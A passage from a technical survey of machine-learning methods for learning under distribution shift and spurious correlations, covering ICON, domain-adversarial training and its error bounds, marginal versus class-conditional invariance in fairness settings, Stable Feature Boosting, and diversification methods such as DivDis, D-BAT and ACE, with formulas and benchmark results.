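which is the probability that two labels drawn independently from them agree. The loss is −log s if the images belong together and −log(1 − s) if they don't. If one digit has a 90% chance of being a 2 and another has 80%, s is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if both are in the same cluster and 1.35 if they are in different ones. In the training set, the class labels decide which images belong together.

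Yue and colleagues look for a classifier that is optimal for both datasets at once, because if the two losses are simply added, a very strong correlation between colour and digit in the training set can outweigh the evidence from the target clusters. In practice they add a penalty on the difference between the two losses, so that training can't lower one and leave the other high. They usually add a self-training loss as well.

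Yue and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is optimal on both datasets under two assumptions. The first is that the target clusters correspond to the classes, which fails if colour separates the target images more clearly than shape does. The second is that the class is the only feature that separates both the training classes and the target clusters. This would fail if the training set had only purple 2s and green 4s and the target data had only green 2s and purple 4s. The target data would form two clear clusters, but shape and colour would each separate them. They recommend collecting more varied target data in such cases.

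They tested the parts of the method on Office-Home and VisDA, the object benchmarks with new image styles.

| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training with FixMatch | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| With agreement on pairs | 74.1% | 82.0% |
| With agreement and penalty (full ICON) | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| Full ICON, twice as many clusters | 69.7% | 78.6% |
| Full ICON, half as many clusters | 67.5% | 76.2% |

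With the wrong number of clusters, most of the gain disappeared. On VisDA, FixMatch's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while ICON's rose almost steadily. Another self-training method labelled most of the target knives as skateboards. It had learned from the training images to tell the two apart by the curved blade and the flat board, but many target knives had board-like parts or backgrounds. The target clusters also reflected handles and wheels, which corrected the error.

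WILDS 2.0, a collection of more realistic tasks, allows a comparison with domain-adversarial training. All scores are for data from new hospitals, places, time periods or types of molecule.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 93.8% |
| Land use from satellites, worst-region accuracy | 34.8% | 34.6% | 39.9% |
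| Animals in camera traps, F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Properties of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 28.3 |

On all five tasks, domain-adversarial training did worse than ignoring the target data, although the first two deficits in non-medical image classification were tiny. ICON's large gain on tumours came mostly from starting with a network pre-trained without labels on both datasets. That pre-training alone reached 91.4%.

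ICON gained almost nothing on the wealth and molecule tasks. No general pre-trained network was available for either, and neither has a well-defined number of classes, so the clustering assumption may fail. Like the benchmarks Garg and colleagues used, these tasks have no attribute that researchers deliberately tied to the class.

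## How enforced invariance can damage prediction

Domain-adversarial training did worse on all five WILDS tasks than a model that ignored the target data. This may be partly because it enforces marginal invariance rather than class-conditional invariance. Under marginal invariance, the representation has the same distribution for every value of an attribute, which can be a property such as colour or the dataset an input comes from. Class-conditional invariance requires this only within each class.

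| | Between attribute groups | Between training and target data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Purple digits match green digits | Training digits match target digits |
| Class-conditional | Purple 2s match green 2s, and purple 4s match green 4s | Training 2s match target 2s, and training 4s match target 4s |

If 2s are equally common among purple and green digits, a representation with class-conditional invariance also has marginal invariance. If 2s are more common in one colour, the two conditions conflict, and any classifier built on a marginally invariant representation makes mistakes.

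### The cost of equal prediction rates

Suppose that 10% of the women and 40% of the men at a clinic have a disease, and that a classifier uses only a representation with marginal invariance between the sexes. Because the representations of women and men have the same distribution, the classifier flags the same share r of each group. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves how much it reduces accuracy.

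In a group with prevalence π, the difference r − π equals the false positives minus the false negatives, both as shares of the group. The error rate e is their sum, so it is at least as large as their difference, and e ≥ |r − π|. Adding the two groups gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The last step holds because the distance from π₀ to π₁ by way of r is never shorter than the direct distance. At the clinic, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one of them is 15% or more. The table shows the best possible results for three choices of r.

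| Share flagged in each group | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 30% (three quarters of the sick men missed) |
| 25% | 15% (a sixth of the healthy women flagged) | 15% (three eighths of the sick men missed) |
| 40% | 30% (a third of the healthy women flagged) | 0% |

More data or a larger network would not help, because a perfect classifier would flag 10% of the women and 40% of the men, and marginal invariance rules that out. Average accuracy can hide the damage. If only a tenth of the patients are men, a classifier that flags 10% of each group has an overall error rate of 3% but misses most of the sick men.

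Partial invariance costs less. If the two prediction rates differ by Δ, the minimum total error falls to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

Class-conditional invariance sets no such minimum on error. It gives both groups the same true-positive and false-positive rates, a condition called equalised odds. A perfect classifier meets this condition because its rates are 100% and 0% in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) therefore uses class-conditional representations as an alternative to demographic parity.

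### The same cost between datasets

Suppose that a training set is 50% cats and 50% dogs, while the target data are 80% cats. An encoder makes the two datasets indistinguishable, and a classifier labels every training image correctly. The classifier therefore labels half of the training images "dog", so it must label half of the target images "dog" too. Only 20% of the target images are dogs, so at least 30% are cats that the classifier labels "dog", which is three eighths of all the target cats.

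Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)², if d_Y ≥ d_Z.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the errors on the training and target data, d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class proportions of the two datasets, and d_Z is the same distance between their representations. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Since d_Y is fixed, matching the representations more closely raises the minimum error. For the cats and dogs with perfect matching, the formula gives only 3.7%, far less than the 30% from counting. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest.

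Giving each dataset its own encoder doesn't avoid the problem, because the bound still holds. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes and to a version of domain-adversarial training in which the discriminator also receives the model's class predictions. If those predictions match between the datasets too, the model still labels half of the target images "dog".

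Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training between three sets of digit images, including MNIST and photographs of house numbers. In all four tests, target accuracy rose sharply during the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept rising. The digit frequencies differ between the three datasets, which fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as image style.

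Equal class proportions don't guarantee success either. In one of their examples, the training inputs are numbers between −1 and 0 and the target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for the upper half of the training inputs and the lower half of the target inputs. A rule that predicts 1 only for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both datasets. An encoder that adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two input distributions identical, but each encoded point now has opposite labels in the two datasets. Any rule based on the encoded inputs is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one dataset, so its two error rates add up to 100%. This is an extreme form of the swap that Yue and colleagues warn about.

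An encoder can also discard information that is needed only for the target data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that a representation may suit the training data better than the target data, and that nobody can observe the resulting error without target labels. It gives examples of partly overlapping datasets where training on the labelled data alone works better than enforcing invariance.

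### Matching classes without target labels

In the cat and dog example, a better goal is to match training cats with target cats and training dogs with target dogs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalised label shift, because it applies the label-shift assumption to the representation instead of the image. They prove that under this condition, the sum of the training and target errors is at most twice the training error on the worst class. If the classifier misclassifies at most 5% of each class in the training data, their sum is at most 10%.

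The difficulty is knowing which target images are cats. Support-matching avoids this problem by comparing balanced bags of images. Most other methods need target labels or pseudo-labels, and wrong pseudo-labels produce wrong matches. For example, if the pseudo-labels come from a model that relies on colour, the encoder learns to give green 2s the same representation as 4s.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues need only the class proportions. They weight each training class by its target share divided by its training share, so cats get 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and dogs get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. They then match the target data to the weighted training data, which are also 80% cats, so no cats have to move into the dog region. They calculate the weights from the model's confusion matrix, as in the correction for label shift. This calculation is exact only if the representations of each class already match across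 the two datasets, so a poor initial representation can give poor weights. Adding the weights improved three existing methods, with the largest gains when the class proportions differed greatly.

This procedure leads to class-conditional invariance if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both datasets. This condition assumes that the classes have not been swapped.

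Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that no representation can remove label shift. Encoding images of cats differently doesn't change how many there are. They also proved that, when class proportions differ between the datasets, a representation cannot have both marginal and class-conditional invariance unless it loses information that distinguishes the classes.

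A classifier can still be perfect on both datasets if class-conditional matching keeps the classes completely separate. The remaining label shift matters when the classes overlap. Suppose 20% of the cats and 20% of the dogs have the same unclear representation. Labelling all these images "dog" gives a training error of 10%, as does labelling them all "cat". On the target data, "dog" gives an error of 16% and "cat" an error of 4%. Weighting the training cats by 1.6 and the training dogs by 0.4 gives the same 16% and 4% on the training set. Luo and Ren prove that class-conditional invariance with the correct weights always makes the weighted training error equal to the target error.

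### Experiments on census records and chest X-rays

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of invariance with ordinary training on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The main experiments widened the difference in prevalence by removing half of the positive examples from one group. The training and test data had the same prevalences, so the results show how much invariance itself harms prediction, but not how well it works in a new setting.

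One dataset came from a Dutch census, and the task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation. After the removal, 20% of the women and 62% of the men had one. The parity gap is the difference between the sexes in how often the model predicts "yes". The error-rate gap measures how much the model's true-positive and false-positive rates differ between the sexes. The researchers also trained separate classifiers, called probes, to recover a person's sex from the representation.

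| Dutch census | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 64% | 81% |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Error-rate gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Probe for sex, everyone (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Probe for sex, within a class (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Marginal invariance worked as designed. The best probe was barely better than chance, and the parity gap almost disappeared. But accuracy fell by 18 points and the error-rate gap became six times as large. The last row suggests that this happened because the encoder can give both sexes the same overall distribution only by placing some women without high-level jobs where it places men who have them. Women and men therefore remain easy to tell apart within each class.

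The loss was larger than the theoretical minimum. On the unmodified Dutch data, where the prevalences differ by 30 percentage points, the two groups' error rates added up to 70 points under marginal invariance.

Across the five tabular datasets, marginal invariance lowered the AUC for the main task by 0.07 to 0.19, while class-conditional invariance lowered it by at most 0.03. Marginal invariance widened the error-rate gap on four of the datasets and narrowed it from 0.15 to 0.11 on the fifth, COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

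The evidence that class-conditional invariance narrows the error-rate gap is less reliable. On the Adult census data, Parikh and colleagues report an average gap of 0.08, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training, but the individual runs they list have gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. On the Dutch data, the individual runs have gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary training. Class-conditional invariance is more accurate than marginal invariance in both the averages and the individual runs.

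The gaps also depend on the threshold for predicting "yes". On Adult, the marginal method's error-rate gap was 0.40 at the threshold chosen on validation data and 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.5 the model predicted "yes" for very few people of either sex, so the gap could only be small.

Marginal invariance did less harm on the chest X-rays, where the two groups' prevalences were closer. After the removal, 21% of the women's test images and 31% of the men's showed edema (fluid in the lungs). For an enlarged heart, the figures were 9% and 16%. Each cell below gives the AUC for the disease, followed by the error-rate gap.

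| Training method | Edema | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84, gap 0.10 | 0.85, gap 0.09 |
| Marginal, medium strength | 0.84, gap 0.02 | 0.85, gap 0.01 |
| Marginal, high strength | 0.83, gap 0.05 | 0.84, gap 0.05 |
| Class-conditional, high strength | 0.83, gap 0.02 | 0.84, gap 0.01 |

Medium pressure towards marginal invariance removed most of the error-rate gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but stronger pressure brought part of the gap back. Ordinary training had encoded more information about sex than the task required, so removing some of it helped.

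Standard adversarial training removed much less of this information. Even with strong adversaries, probes recovered sex from the X-ray representations with an AUC of about 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from such methods because the methods removed only part of the information.

### What class-conditional invariance costs

Class-conditional invariance makes it hard to give accurate probabilities to both groups. Suppose the clinic's classifier flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones in each sex. By Bayes' theorem, a flagged woman has a 47% chance of being sick and a flagged man an 84% chance. A classifier whose only input is the flag must give both the same probability. In the edema experiment, the difference between the sexes in the average error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.01 with ordinary training to 0.07 with class-conditional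 invariance and 0.10 with marginal invariance.

Enforced invariance can also remove medical differences within a class. If the women who have a disease tend to have a milder form than the men, matching the two groups forces the encoder to give some mild and severe cases the same representation.

Class-conditional invariance still holds when prevalence changes. If sick women still look the same and only their number changes, their representations keep the same distribution. Marginal invariance depends on the mix of sick and healthy patients in each group, so it can break when that mix changes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalences and tested them as the prevalences became increasingly unequal. The marginal method's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-conditional method's error-rate gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

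### Why the training and test data must differ

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that marginal invariance cannot improve accuracy when the training and test data have the same distribution. They divide an input's features into those caused by the condition and those caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion's appearance belongs to the first group and the patient's skin pigmentation to the second. They call a dataset unbiased if pigmentation adds no information about the label once the lesion's appearance is known.

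1. Invariance removes something only if ordinary training would have used pigmentation. A well-trained model uses it only if it helps to predict the training labels, so the training data must be biased.
2. Removing pigmentation does no harm only if it adds no information about the test labels, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased, so invariance can be useful and harmless only if the training and test data differ.

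The proof assumes enough training data for an ordinary model to learn to ignore irrelevant features. With few examples, invariance might still help by limiting what the model can fit.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether invariance helps when the training and test data do differ. They used five medical image datasets, with 11 combinations of dataset and attribute and 660 training runs in total. In the training data, they altered the images or labels of half the sick patients in one group, or removed those patients. They tested on unaltered data.

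| Difference between groups | Real-world example | Change to the training data | Effect of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Doctors diagnose one group later, when the disease looks different | Blurred the images | Helped the affected group if the attribute was easy to predict from the image |
| Prevalence | The disease is more common in one group | Removed the patients | Little benefit |
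| Annotation | Hospitals label the groups by different rules | Relabelled the patients as healthy | Little benefit |

When the attribute was hard to predict from the image, enforcing invariance lowered accuracy for both groups. This is likely because the few features that reveal such an attribute also carry information about the disease, so the encoder can't remove the attribute information without damaging the disease information. A class-conditional method showed the same trends.

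These results are discouraging for methods that try to correct sampling bias by enforcing invariance on the training set alone, since removing patients from one group is a mild form of that bias. The experiments did not include unlabelled target data, so they don't rule out methods that also learn from it.

### Where invariance can help

How much enforcing invariance damages prediction depends heavily on the dataset on which it is enforced. In the skewed training set of coloured digits, 96.6% of the purple digits and 7.3% of the green digits are 2s. If a classifier predicts 2 equally often for both colours, its error rates on the two colours must add up to at least 89.3 percentage points. In the target data, 2s make up half of each colour, so this minimum is zero and an encoder can remove colour without removing shape. Null-sampling therefore trains its encoder on such target data, but this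 requires knowing the colour of each target digit.

Invariance also has some theoretical support. Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound on the target error, made up of the training error, the distance between the two input distributions and the difference between the two correct labelling rules. Matching the representations can therefore work if one labelling rule remains nearly right for both datasets after encoding. Zhao and Gordon similarly proved that if the best decision rules for two groups are close, invariance helps make the groups' error rates similar, although both rates may be high.

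Equal prediction rates may also be a goal in themselves, for example if an employer wants to invite the same share of women and men to interviews. The bound then describes how much this choice reduces agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, disagreeing with them may be acceptable.

Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal invariance when prevalences differ substantially. They think weaker versions of it may be useful, and that invariance may also help when adapting to a target dataset without labels, where class-conditional matching is harder.

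### Using an unstable feature instead of removing it

An invariant model ignores colour, even when colour could improve its predictions on the target data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes Stable Feature Boosting, a five-step adaptation method that relearns how to use colour from a shape model's pseudo-labels.

1. Run the shape model on the target digits. Its probabilities must be calibrated.
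2. Draw a pseudo-label for each digit from these probabilities. If the model gives a digit a 75% chance of being a 2, the pseudo-label is "2" three times out of four.
3. Estimate how often the pseudo-labels are right for true 2s (ε₂) and true 4s (ε₄). For a calibrated model, its own probabilities are enough for this.
4. Train a second model to predict the pseudo-label from colour, and correct its output for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
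5. Combine the corrected colour model with the shape model.

The correction in step 4 is

P(2 | colour) = [P(pseudo-label "2" | colour) + ε₄ − 1] / (ε₂ + ε₄ − 1).

In the earlier example, the shape model was right on 75% of the digits and the colour rule on 90%. The formula also gives 90% for random pseudo-labels. If the shape model is always 75% certain and the classes are equally common, the pseudo-labels are right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Then 60% of the purple digits get the pseudo-label "2", and (0.60 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 90%.

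When the classes are equally common, step 5 multiplies the odds from the two models. For a purple digit whose shape suggests a 2, the odds in favour of a 2 are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1. If the shape suggests a 4, they are 1/3 × 9 = 3 to 1. The combined model now follows colour when colour and shape disagree, and it is 90% accurate. If the classes were not equally common, the method would also divide by the overall odds of a 2, to avoid counting them twice.

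The 2023 experiments on Coloured MNIST came close to this ideal. The correlation between colour and label in the training data was reversed in the test data.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adaptation | 70.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adaptation | 88.1% |
| Ordinary training on labelled test-domain data | 89.9% |

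Plain self-training can't achieve this if the student uses the same features as its teacher, the shape model, because the student can match the teacher's most likely labels perfectly by copying it. On a synthetic dataset with a similar structure, adding ordinary pseudo-labelling to an invariant model left its accuracy at 74.9%, while Stable Feature Boosting reached 89.2%.

The gains were smaller on PACS, a set of object images in four styles. Adaptation raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in each style, for example from 69.7% to 71.8% on sketches. On Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images from several hospitals, the method did about as well as other carefully tuned methods.

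The theory's requirement that shape and colour be independent within each class may be stricter than necessary. Adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on a synthetic dataset that violated it. But some kinds of dependence would make the method fail. If a digit's label depended only on whether its shape and colour agreed, neither feature alone would predict the label, so the shape model's predictions would be useless as training labels.

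In practice, the harder requirement is a stable model to start from. That model must also be calibrated, because errors in its probabilities carry over into both the correction and the final combination.

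## Choosing among rules that fit the biased labels equally well

If a training set contains only purple 2s and green 4s, colour and shape fit the labels equally well, so training does not reliably produce a model that uses shape. Self-training does not push a model that has learned the colour rule towards shape. Diversification methods train several predictors that all fit the labels but disagree on the unlabelled target data, then use a little extra information to choose between them.

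### How DivDis works

Lee and colleagues named their method DivDis after its two stages, diversify and disambiguate. It uses one network with a shared encoder and several heads, which are final layers that each make a separate prediction from the encoder's representation.

1. Run all heads on a batch of labelled training images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. Update the network so that every head predicts the training labels better, while the heads' predictions on the target images become closer to statistically independent.
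3. Repeat until training settles.
4. Label a few target images and keep the head that classifies them best.

The loss for the first three steps is

L = Σᵢ Cᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where Cᵢ is the error of head i on the training labels and the λs are weights. The second term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data,

I(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))],

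summed over all pairs of classes. It is zero if one head's prediction is no help in guessing the other's. The third term measures how far each head's mix of predicted classes is from an expected mix p(y), usually that of the training set. Without it, a head could label every target image "2", since a constant prediction is independent of everything.

Suppose one head has learned to classify by colour, and the target data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of digit and colour. The table shows what the second head could do.

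| Second head | Purple 2 | Green 2 | Purple 4 | Green 4 | Mutual information with colour head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "2" | "4" | "2" | "4" | 0.69 |
| Colour reversed | "4" | "2" | "4" | "2" | 0.69 |
| "2" only if 2-shaped and purple | "2" | "4" | "4" | "4" | 0.22 |
| "2" if 2-shaped or purple | "2" | "2" | "2" | "4" | 0.22 |
| Shape | "2" | "2" | "4" | "4" | 0 |

The second row shows why the method uses mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement. A reversed colour rule disagrees with the colour head on every digit but still depends only on colour.

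In this example, shape is the only rule that fits the training labels and is independent of colour. To fit the labels, the second head must label purple 2s "2" and green 4s "4". It therefore labels at least half of the purple digits "2" and at most half of the green digits "2". Independence requires these shares to be equal, which is possible only if both are exactly half, so the head must also label every green 2 "2" and every purple 4 "4".

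### Picking a head with a few labels

The shape and colour heads disagree on green 2s and purple 4s, so the true label of a single green 2 is enough to choose between them. DivDis therefore ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ and uses labels for the top-ranked images. Labels for random images also work but are less efficient, because half of the digits fit both rules. Five random images have a 97% chance of including at least one on which the heads disagree.

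Real heads also make other mistakes. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 log(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best two. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and δ = 5%, the formula gives 36 labels.

A more common method is to label the images on which a single model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the training data contain a spurious correlation. A model that relies on that correlation is confident about the images it gets wrong, so this method never selects them. Disagreement between heads can reveal such images even when both heads are confident.

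A person can sometimes choose among the heads without target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and one training image was enough to tell the heads apart. Heat maps would be less useful for coloured digits, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

### Results with a perfect correlation

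Lee and colleagues removed all minority examples from the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They kept the original target data and used 16 target labels to choose between two heads. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
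| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse on wavy hair, and its average accuracy there was also lower, at 80.6% compared with 87.0%. Ordinary training had apparently already learned most of the right rule, so forcing the heads apart did more harm than good.

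Ordinary training used no target labels in this comparison. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four target labels also beat two methods that trained on 128 target labels. One method added the labelled examples to its training set, and the other retrained the network's last layer on them.

The gain depends on training the heads to differ. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds and used target labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. Both networks had relied on the background. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that repeated samples from a single language model can have the same problem when it writes code. Leaving details out of task descriptions made answers 2.8 times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks every sample followed the same interpretation, so comparing samples did not reveal that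 the description was ambiguous.

DivDis helped much less with a shortcut that had arisen naturally. On chest X-rays where a drain indicates a collapsed lung, it raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737 and left it almost unchanged for patients with one.

### D-BAT trains models in sequence

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time. D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) trains a first model in the ordinary way and then freezes it. A second, separate model learns the same training labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled data:

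A = −log(p₁(2) · p₂(4) + p₁(4) · p₂(2)).

Here p₁(2) is the probability that the first model gives to "2", and so on. If both models are 99% sure that a green 2 is a "4", the penalty is 3.92. If the second is instead 99% sure of "2", the penalty is 0.02. The two models can also be trained at the same time, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. Training them together can also keep both from learning the simplest rule, which is sometimes the right one.

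The second model also provides a rough estimate of how large the first model's target error could be. If some rule is right on both datasets, that error cannot exceed the first model's greatest possible disagreement, on the target data, with a rule that fits the training labels. D-BAT searches for the rule that disagrees most, so the disagreement between the two models approximates this upper limit.

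In one test, each of the ten digits had its own colour in training and random colours in testing. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, and the better of D-BAT's two models reached 90.2%. D-BAT did about as well when the training and test sets contained only the digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled images only 5 to 9. On joined images of digits and vehicles, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other non-vehicles. The researchers picked the better model using labelled validation images that did not follow the shortcut, so these results also depended on extra labels.

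### How the unlabelled mix changes the answer

DivDis and D-BAT make different assumptions about how often the two rules disagree. Let r be the share of unlabelled digits that still follow the colour rule. The rest are equal numbers of green 2s and purple 4s.

Suppose that the second DivDis head labels a share s of these exceptions by shape and the rest by colour. It then predicts "2" for a share r + (1 − r)(1 − s) of the purple digits and (1 − r)s of the green ones. The head is independent of colour when the two are equal, which requires

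s = 1 / (2(1 − r)).

If half of the digits follow the colour rule, s is 1 and the head has learned shape. If a quarter do, s is two thirds, and if none do, s is one half. If more than half do, s would have to be greater than 1, so the head can become fully independent only by mislabelling some purple 2s and green 4s.

D-BAT works best at r = 0, where disagreeing with the colour rule on every digit is the same as labelling by shape. Any purple 2 in the unlabelled data pushes the second model towards predicting "4", which contradicts the training labels.

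Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for points on a plane in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means "out of distribution"), then tested it on images. On the joined digits and vehicles, each method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower on other mixes than on its best one. The differences were smaller on a version of CelebA where hair colour and sex were perfectly correlated in training. The table gives average accuracy, with DivDis changed to train its heads one after the other, as D-BAT does.

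| Unlabelled faces that follow the shortcut | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| All | 74.6% | 73.2% |

If all the unlabelled faces follow the shortcut, the two rules give the same answer on every image, so training the heads to disagree can't help. Changing the strength of the disagreement term or adding more heads did not make up for an unfavourable mix of unlabelled faces.

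Some of the earlier successes came from favourable data. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in half of the target images, which suits DivDis. In the ten-colour test, a random colour matches its digit only a tenth of the time, which is close to ideal for D-BAT.

### Why the network and its pre-training matter

Searching for rules that disagree with one another is not enough to find the right one. Suppose the target data are one green 2 and one purple 4, so the correct answers are "2, 4". The other answers are "2, 2", "4, 4" and "4, 2". Any two of these agree on at most one digit, yet none gets more than one digit right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n target inputs there can be 2n − 1 rules that are this different from one another and no better than chance. The search succeeds only if the network already tends to learn rules like the one people want.

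They tested how much this matters on the fully correlated Waterbirds dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy for D-BAT's second model and DivDis's better head. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network and pre-training | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled photographs | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16, labelled photographs | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
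| ResNet-50, contrastive | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16, filling in hidden patches | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

The best pre-trained model differed between datasets. On Office-Home, the transformer pre-trained on labelled photographs did best with both methods, although DivDis lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 70.7%. On Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues obtained 70.5% with DivDis, well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and turned off image augmentation, which may explain part of the gap.

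The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both shortcuts fitted the training labels perfectly. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the first shortcut and had no relation to the second, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When the shortcuts swapped roles, it reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT starts from the rule its first model learned, so it needs unlabelled data that contradict that rule.

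Training three to five heads gave DivDis no meaningful improvement over two, and training 64 made it worse. More heads did help on a task that Lee and colleagues built from four joined images, each of which predicted the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number image from 66.5% to 75.1%. On the hardest of the four, a CIFAR photograph, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, little better than guessing.

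### When the heads disagree about something irrelevant

The argument that the second head must learn shape assumes that it treats a purple 2 the same way in both datasets. This assumption could fail if a new scanner added a thin grey border to every target image. The second head could then label images without a border by colour and bordered images by stroke thickness, and it would make no training errors. If thickness is unrelated to colour and half of the strokes are thick, the head would also be independent of the colour head and predict both classes equally often. Its loss would be as low as a shape head's.

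Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails in this way whenever telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. Large networks can tell the datasets apart more easily, so they needed a weaker disagreement term. The term's weight ranged from 1 to 0.000001 across the experiments. A weak term is also safer if the first model is already right, because a strong one would force the second model into errors.

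A few target labels can reveal that neither head is useful, but one label cannot. On 16 digits where a shape head and a colour head disagree, the shape head is right every time and the colour head never is. A thickness head and a colour head would each be right about eight times, so neither would be useful, but a single label would still favour one of them.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled dataset. The models therefore cannot learn to distinguish such a dataset from the training data, but the method also has no data showing which new combinations occur in use.

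### Disagreeing only where the rules differ

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) requires the heads to disagree on only some of the target data. Its method, ACE, is a form of self-training that gives the heads opposite pseudo-labels.

1. Choose a lower bound on the share of target images where the two rules disagree, for example 10%.
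2. For each target image, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely it is that the first head predicts "2" and the second "4", and the reverse.
3. Select the images most likely to belong to each kind of disagreement, here 5% of the data for each.
4. Train both heads on these opposite pseudo-labels and on the labelled training data.
5. Repeat for every batch, raising the selected share gradually from zero to the bound.

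Suppose that 10,000 target digits include 500 green 2s and 500 purple 4s. A bound of 10% selects 500 images for each kind of disagreement, so a shape head and a colour head can satisfy it exactly. A bound of 50% selects 5,000 images in total, of which at least 4,000 are purple 2s or green 4s, and one of the two heads has to mislabel each of those.

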